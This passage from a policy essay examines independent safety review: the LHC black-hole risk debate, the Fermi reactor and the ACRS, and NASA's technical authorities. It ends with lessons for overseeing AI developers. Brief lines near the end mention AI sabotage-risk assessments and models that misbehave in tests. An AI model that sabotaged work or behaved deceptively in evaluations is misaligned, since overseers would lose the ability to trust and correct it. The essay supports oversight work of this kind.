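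The physicist De Rujula replied that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. That is a weak answer, because expected deaths are an ordinary way to compare risks. A better reply is that the evidence from the Moon and the stars gives only an upper bound on the risk, not an estimate of it, and Kent agreed that the risk might be zero. Jaffe and colleagues relied mainly on theory, and pointed out that no bound holds if critics may assume arbitrarily bad physics.

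In a 2004 book, the federal judge Richard Posner weighed RHIC's benefits against its costs and risks. He valued its research at $2.1 billion and its costs at $1.7 billion. He then subtracted $500 million for the risk of human extinction, assuming a one-in-a-million chance over ten years and a loss of $500 trillion. The result was a net loss of $100 million. Johnson changed two of Posner's guesses, the yearly value of the research and the value of a life, and got a net gain of $1.1 billion. The calculation depends too heavily on guesses to settle whether to run the machine.

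Critics also doubted that the reviewers were impartial. In 2000 the physicist Francesco Calogero wrote that many colleagues seemed to care more about the public relations effect of their statements than about objectivity. Particle physicists had reason to worry about politics, since the US Congress had cancelled a giant collider in Texas in 1993 after spending $2 billion. A threat to their careers could make weak reassurance look strong to them, even though they would also have died in the disaster and so had no motive to run a machine they thought deadly.

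### When the safety argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, raised a problem that would remain even with impartial reviewers. A safety report gives the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. Readers need the probability of disaster allowing for the chance that it is not. If *X* means that the disaster happens and *A* that the argument is sound, then

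P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. The argument looks excellent, but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. If it is flawed, disaster is still unlikely, say one in a thousand. The total is then

P(X) = (10^−9 × 0.999) + (10^−3 × 10^−3) ≈ 1.001 × 10^−6

or about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the scientists refined their estimate from one in a billion to one in a trillion, the total would barely change, but if they halved the chance of a flaw, it would fall by about half.

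A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. RHIC's safety case had a gap, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, when the machine had been running for five years. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year.

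Ord and colleagues imagined a society willing to accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. Even if the safety argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to stay within that limit. They thought that nobody had justified such a low figure and that the 2008 review should not be treated as final.

The numbers in this example are invented, so they do not show that the LHC had a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the Earth. Nobody knows how to estimate the chance of disaster given a flaw in the safety argument. That chance could be extremely small, since a mistake about white dwarfs does not make black holes stable. The flaw that Tegmark and Bostrom found turned out not to matter much.

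A second argument also helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk in the example falls to about two in a billion. CERN had several arguments, and Ord and colleagues praised the way Giddings and Mangano combined them. But these arguments share some physics, and the same people checked them, so their errors may not be independent.

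The formula also applies to an AI developer that reports a tiny risk of sabotage. METR's criticism of Anthropic's tests in March 2026 was in effect about P(A), the chance that the argument is sound.

### The attempts to stop the machine in court

Several people asked courts to intervene, but by late 2009 no court had ruled on the physics. A Swiss court dismissed one case because CERN has immunity under its treaty with Switzerland. In Germany, a plaintiff sued to make the government use its CERN membership to stop the LHC from running at full power. The suit failed, and an appeal to the Federal Constitutional Court was pending when Johnson last had news of it. The European Court of Human Rights sent a short e-mail refusing a request for emergency measures, without giving reasons.

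Walter Wagner, who had written the letter about RHIC, sued the US Department of Energy in Hawaii with Luis Sancho. They argued that the government could not help fund and build the LHC without first studying its environmental impact. In 2008 Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case because the American role was too small for the environmental law to apply. She accepted that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but suggested it belonged in politics. For the LHC, that mainly meant CERN's council, where each of the 20 member states had one vote and the rest of the world had none.

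### How a judge could decide without settling the physics

Johnson thought that a judge who did consider the merits of such a case would find the usual legal tests useless. American courts often decide whether to halt an activity temporarily by weighing the harm to each side. The end of the world outweighs any delay to an experiment, so under that test alone a crank could stop any research too complicated for a judge to follow. But if judges always refused to hear such cases, no outsider could challenge what a group of scientists had agreed.

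He did find a precedent for acting on a small risk. In 1946 a federal appeals court sided with a railway that feared a coal company's digging would cause a landslide. The judges conceded that a disaster was unlikely, but refused to "gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

Johnson proposed that judges examine the scientists and the structure of their argument, since they cannot check the equations. He suggested four questions:

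- Is the underlying theory new, or changing quickly?
- Could the scientists have made mistakes in their calculations, observations or assumptions?
- Could groupthink or the organisation's culture have led honest people to overlook a danger?
- Do the scientists stand to gain from a particular answer?

A judge can pursue all four by questioning witnesses and ordering the laboratory to hand over documents. Johnson's preliminary answers were unfavourable to CERN. He cited how quickly one safety argument had replaced another, and a talk in August 2008 in which John Ellis of the 2008 group told colleagues that the best way to end the debate was to get the LHC working. According to CERN's own analysis, a dangerous black hole could grow unnoticed for a very long time, so a working machine would prove little about safety. Johnson still took no position on whether a judge should stop the LHC.

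His questions help a judge estimate the chance that the safety argument is flawed. They are much less helpful for estimating the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, because a biased panel can still reach the right conclusion. Bad answers are therefore a better reason to order a new review than to ban the experiment. Kent wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to take part in the review well before the experiment began, and he wanted an agreed limit on the risk. Ord and colleagues endorsed Calogero's proposal for two teams, one to assess the danger as objectively as possible and the other to try to prove that it is real.

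Finding such experts would be hard. Ellis doubted that even well-educated physicists from other fields could follow Giddings and Mangano's paper. But CERN would have had time to look, because soon after his talk an electrical fault damaged the LHC and delayed its first collisions by more than a year. CERN then planned to begin at half the design energy. Plaga had recommended a gradual start as a safety measure, but CERN chose the lower energy for engineering reasons.

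## Reactors and space shuttles: technical reviewers with formal standing

CERN appointed the people who reviewed its collider. In the United States, by contrast, since 1957 a company that wants to build a nuclear power plant has needed a review by a committee of outside experts, whose report becomes public. Congress required this after a dispute about a reactor near Detroit. NASA gave its engineers a formal right to withhold agreement after losing two space shuttles and 14 astronauts.

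### A warning about a reactor near Detroit

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company (PRDC), a consortium of utilities, applied to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to build a reactor on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. The AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power. PRDC planned a fast breeder cooled by liquid sodium. A breeder makes more fuel than it uses. The AEC already had a much smaller one in Idaho. Part of its core had melted during an experiment in November 1955, after an operator misunderstood an order and used the slower of two ways to shut the reactor down.

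The AEC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a group of outside experts, examined PRDC's plans. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), a history written for the AEC's successor, recounts that the committee reported to the AEC's general manager on 6 June 1956. The committee had found no evidence that the reactor was unsafe, but had too little information to be sure it could run at this site "without public hazard". The members wanted to know why the Idaho reactor had become unstable and whether PRDC's containment would hold if the core melted. They doubted that anyone would find out before PRDC planned to start the reactor.

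The members had agreed on the letter but disagreed about how likely the proposed experiments were to settle the doubts. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard professor who led the committee's work on fast reactors, was about 95% confident that they would, while some colleagues put the chance as low as 50%. Brooks thought the committee should take the most cautious view of the hazard, and the AEC should then decide what probability of an accident to accept. He also warned that new technologies always bring "surprises", often in details that seem trivial but turn out to affect safety. He thought building a prototype was the best way to find them.

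The AEC's staff agreed that evidence was missing, but expected PRDC and the AEC to obtain it during construction. If they failed, the AEC could refuse a licence to operate. In early August the commissioners voted 3–1 to issue what they called a conditional construction permit. A week later the committee's chairman, Rogers McCullough, told his colleagues that he did not think the AEC had gone against their advice, because it had tied the project to further research.

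### How the report came out

Thomas Murray, the commissioner who voted against the permit, had already read the warning's conclusions to a House subcommittee on 29 June, in support of the AEC's request for research money. He also told Senator Clinton Anderson about the warning. Anderson chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress. On 28 June, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, had told the subcommittee that he would attend PRDC's ground-breaking ceremony on 8 August, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to allow construction.

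Anderson asked for the whole letter. AEC officials feared that advisers would be less useful if outsiders could read their advice, and that people would misunderstand the letter without knowing about the discussions around it. They offered it to Anderson on condition that he keep it confidential, and he sent it back. They refused to give it to the governor of Michigan.

The fear about candour was reasonable, but the AEC had not withheld the letter consistently. Its licensing director had given PRDC a copy in mid-June, so the company could read the doubts about its reactor while the state's governor could not. The AEC published the letter on 9 October, after three trade unions had challenged the permit, and admitted that asking for confidentiality had been a mistake.

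President Eisenhower did not reappoint Murray when his term ended in June 1957. Murray had also clashed with Strauss over nuclear weapons, so the reactor may not have been the reason.

### The 1957 law and the Supreme Court

Congress made the committee permanent later in 1957. The new law required the committee to review every application for a commercial power reactor and made its reports public, except for classified material (Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve, 2026, *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing*). General Electric supported publication. An executive of the insurer Liberty Mutual wanted a strong committee but worried that public controversy would discourage people from joining. The Joint Committee's staff did not believe that experts would change their findings merely because the public could read them.

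The unions, which had many members around Detroit and Toledo, got a hearing in 1957 before an examiner borrowed from the Federal Communications Commission. Four members of the committee testified that they stood by the letter. But the AEC's licensing director had told staff not to testify voluntarily for anyone but the agency, and had warned its consultants that doing so might break conflict-of-interest laws. No atomic expert volunteered to testify for the unions. During the hearing the AEC also signed a contract to give PRDC up to $4.45 million of research and other help. The commissioners confirmed the permit in 1959, when construction was well under way.

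An appeals court ruled the permit illegal by 2–1 in 1960. The U.S. Supreme Court restored it 7–2 in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961), holding that the AEC could postpone its definitive finding on safety until PRDC applied to operate the plant. Justice William Douglas objected that by then the company would have spent millions and "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". He called the permit "a light-hearted approach" to a deadly process, as the Los Angeles Times' *50 years after ‘we almost lost Detroit’* (2016) recalls.

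The court did not decide whether the reactor was safe. Archibald Cox, who argued the government's case, told Anderson that the law gave judges no power to second-guess the AEC on safety. He accepted that the AEC could therefore make mistakes nobody else could correct, but he still thought the agency was less likely than a court to misjudge a reactor.

### Whether the 1966 accident proved the committee right

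In 1956 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recommended a gradual start for the Enrico Fermi plant, and in October 1962 it reviewed an application to run the reactor at no more than one megawatt of heat (Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962)).

On 5 October 1966, operators shut the reactor down after radiation alarms sounded while they were raising the power. Two fuel assemblies had partly melted. According to Touran (2022), a piece of zirconium had broken off beneath the core and blocked 97% of the coolant flow to those assemblies. The operators had noticed odd temperatures earlier and suspected a blockage, so they had moved some assemblies and raised the power again to investigate.

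The loose piece that helped cause the meltdown came from a safety feature. A steel cone under the core directed the sodium upwards and would spread out any molten fuel so that it could not collect and restart the chain reaction. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof*, builders added zirconium plates late in construction to protect the cone from the heat of melting fuel. The committee had raised this danger in 1956.

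The accident closely fits Brooks's warning about surprises. A prototype might have exposed the weak plates, but only if it had included the same late addition. The accident gives less support to the committee's other doubts. The instability seen in Idaho did not cause the melting, and nobody was hurt. The AEC's staff had expected the containment to cope with a credible accident, and this accident did not show otherwise.

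The committee had said only that nobody could yet rule out a meltdown, which was correct in 1956 regardless of what happened ten years later. The accident also doesn't show whether the AEC was right to accept the risk, because a partial meltdown without casualties could have followed either a reckless decision or a sensible one. Murray and the unions had a better argument about the procedure, because the people near the plant could not see the evidence when the AEC made its decision.

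### How the committee works now

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, which separated regulating reactors from promoting them. The ACRS has up to 15 members, whom the NRC's commissioners appoint for four-year terms. The members work part-time, for at most 130 days a year, and report directly to the commissioners, not the NRC's staff.

The committee reviews a reactor's safety after the staff have drafted their own evaluation. It questions the staff and the applicant, usually in public, and writes a report. If it recommends changes, the staff must publish a reply explaining what they will do or why they disagree. The commissioners settle any remaining dispute. The committee therefore has no veto, but the commissioners cannot ignore its advice without leaving a public record.

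The committee reported that the NRC had fully adopted, or would fully adopt, about 85% of its recommendations in the 2023 financial year, and would adopt the rest in part. That may mean the NRC's staff take advice seriously, or that the committee seldom asks for anything they would refuse. In its reviews of the six sites approved for new reactors since 2000, the committee recommended action only once, when it asked the staff to be clearer about the danger of explosions from accidents on the Mississippi River near the Grand Gulf site.

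The committee's review of NuScale's small reactor is better evidence of its influence. In 2020 the committee found the design safe enough to build but listed several unresolved problems. One was that the reactor might restart after a shutdown because of water low in boron, an element that damps the chain reaction. NuScale changed the design, and the committee recommended approval of the new version.

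Such reviews are fairly cheap. In 2023 the committee cost $5.4 million and produced 22 reports, or about $245,000 each, not counting the time applicants and NRC staff spend on them. Bowen and colleagues estimate that reviews took up 3% to 11% of the time needed to license a new reactor. One of the three, Richard Meserve, used to chair the NRC, so he knows the committee's value first hand and may be inclined to defend it, but the estimate is based on public dates.

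### The order of May 2025 and the committee's position in 2026

On 23 May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to cut the committee's staff and functions to the "minimum necessary" under the law and to focus its reviews on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy" (Federal Register, 2025). Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Government Executive (2025) that this made little sense, because the committee had recently added members who understood the new kinds of reactor companies wanted to build.

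The order could not repeal the 1957 law. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* describes reviews of new reactors and of proposed safety standards as the committee's minimum duties. But the NRC had added other duties by regulation, including a review whenever an old plant seeks to extend its licence. After the order, the NRC exempted two such plants, Perry in Ohio and Clinton in Illinois, from that review, citing the order.

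Bowen and colleagues criticise the NRC for exempting itself from its own rules, although they agree that most extensions no longer need an automatic review. The NRC had approved 89 extensions by July 2025, so few further ones are likely to raise new issues. Bowen and colleagues are more worried about who decides which cases the committee sees. Trump had dismissed an NRC commissioner without giving cause, and the remaining commissioners told Congress that they feared further dismissals. If these commissioners choose the cases, they may not send the committee those that could embarrass the White House.

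A lawyer for General Electric made much the same argument to Congress in 1962. He wanted the committee to be able to skip unimportant cases, but thought it should decide for itself which ones to skip. If the staff decided, he said, people would doubt whether the committee was an effective check on the staff. Congress instead let the AEC decide which changes to existing licences the committee should review.

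By April 2026 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had nine members, down from 12 in 2023, and three members' terms end in mid-2027 (Bailey, *Request to Solicit for the Appointment of a New Member*, 2026). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission advertised for new members in May, and the committee's chairman and two colleagues met the commissioners in public on 5 June (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Meeting with Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, 2026).

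The committee's role may shrink further. The NRC's list of rule changes for 2026 includes "Rescission of Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Functions". The NRC could use a new rule to end reviews required only by its own regulations, but only Congress can end those required by the Atomic Energy Act. The *Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act* (2026), a July U.S. House bill by Representative Diana Harshbarger, would amend that act. Under an earlier draft with the same title, the committee would have reviewed only the applications that the NRC sent it.

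### Engineers' objections before Challenger and Columbia

NASA's safety reviewers long depended on the programmes they reviewed. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which studied the second shuttle loss, found that NASA funded its reliability office in the early 1960s from the human spaceflight budget, and that the office had disappeared from the organisation chart by 1963. Contractors and project offices then ran their own safety work. Congress tried to create an independent safety body after a fire on the ground killed three astronauts in 1967.

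On the evening before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, warned that the cold could make the rubber seals in the booster joints fail. The company at first advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. After NASA managers challenged this advice, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers and approved the launch. The senior NASA officials who made the final decision never heard about the objection. A seal failed, and all seven astronauts died.

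In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam hit Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers asked for military cameras to photograph the damage, but mission managers did not pursue the request. The managers had seen foam strikes on earlier flights and had come to regard them as a maintenance problem. The engineers needed the pictures to prove that the shuttle was in danger, but had to show that it was in danger before they could get them. Columbia broke up on its return, killing another seven astronauts.

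In both cases engineers raised the danger in time, but the people they had to persuade were responsible for keeping to a schedule.

### A technical authority with its own budget

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority. According to Spaceflight Now, its powers were to include:

- setting technical standards for the shuttle, and being the only body that could grant a waiver from them
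- running the systems for analysing failures and reporting hazards
- deciding what counts as an abnormal event
- verifying independently that a shuttle was ready to launch

NASA Headquarters would fund the authority directly, so that the shuttle programme could not cut its budget. Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board, said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins" (quoted by Warwick). The power to define an abnormal event mattered because managers had grown used to the foam strikes.

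NASA set up an Independent Technical Authority in its chief engineer's office, outside the shuttle programme's chain of command. SpaceRef reported that the group checking NASA's progress was satisfied that this met the board's intent. In separate observations, seven of the group's members criticised NASA's leaders, whose failings they thought had made the return to flight slower and costlier than necessary.

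NASA later divided the work among three technical authorities, for engineering, safety and health, with their own staff at its centres. A programme manager can formally accept a significant safety risk only if the relevant authorities agree. If the risk is to people, the astronauts or someone who speaks for them must also consent.

At NASA, anyone on the team who disagrees with a decision can back it despite their doubts or register a formal dissent. In a dissent, both sides submit the facts and their reasons in writing to the next level of management and of technical authority. If they still disagree, the dispute can go as far as NASA's administrator, who makes the final decision.

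Before Discovery's flight in July 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching because more foam might come off the tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not press the matter, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery came back safely, though one safe flight does not show that Griffin judged the risk correctly. He knew about the objection when he decided to launch, whereas the officials who launched Challenger had not known about Thiokol's.

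### Dissent inside the nuclear regulator

NRC employees who disagree with a decision its staff have already made can submit a written case, called a differing professional opinion. A manager appoints a small panel, including someone from a list the employee suggests. The panel reports to a senior manager, who decides the case, and the employee can appeal to the head of the NRC's staff. NRC policy forbids retaliation.

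In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued that the plant should close until its owner proved that important equipment could survive earthquakes on nearby faults. An NRC panel disagreed, and in 2014 the head of the agency's staff rejected his appeal, but people who had studied his evidence had to answer him in writing.

But they all worked for the agency whose decision he was challenging, and a ban on retaliation may not stop a manager from quietly passing over a troublesome employee for promotion. The procedure also covers disputes inside the agency. It doesn't cover conversations with outsiders, for which the researchers OpenAI dismissed wanted written rules.

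### What an AI review body could copy

Congress could give AI reviewers the same legal standing as the ACRS without waiting for the science to mature. A law could require a review of every very large training run and every hacking test with reduced safeguards, so reviewers would not need the laboratory's invitation. The EU's scientific panel, by comparison, needs grounds for suspicion before it can raise an alert. The law could also require the regulator to answer each recommendation in writing, and let the reviewers decide which routine cases to skip.

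The ACRS's reports could also be a model, although AI laboratories would want to keep more information secret. In four recent years the committee held 55% of its meetings entirely in public, closed part of another 38% to protect commercial information, and closed 7% completely. An AI panel might have to close most of its meetings, but it could still publish its conclusions and recommendations.

Reviewers would need to start early, because Douglas's point about momentum applies to a laboratory that has spent $1 billion training a model and is then told it may not use it. A two-stage permit works only if the regulator is willing to refuse the second stage.

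The 1956 committee did useful work even though the field was immature. Nobody had run a fast breeder reactor of that size, and the members could not agree on the odds, but they could list the missing evidence and the experiments that might supply it. AI reviewers could do the same for a model whose developer cannot explain why it misbehaves in tests.

NASA's technical authority depends more on accumulated engineering knowledge. It can refuse a waiver only if a written requirement exists, and it has to know what is normal to recognise an abnormal event. Shuttle engineers had temperature limits, test data and records of earlier flights. AI developers have few such agreed limits, and a new model may behave differently from the last one.

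They could still write simple limits of their own, such as the stopping rules an ethics panel might require before a hacking test, and let only someone outside the research team waive them. Such limits would be crude and would sometimes stop harmless tests.

Staffing may be the hardest part to copy. Decades of nuclear power have produced engineers, academics and former plant operators who can spend up to 130 days a year reviewing other people's reactors. Many of the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, or own shares in those companies. A government that wanted a 15-member AI committee would have to pay its members well, make them give up those shares, and give them enough access to keep their knowledge current after they left the labs.
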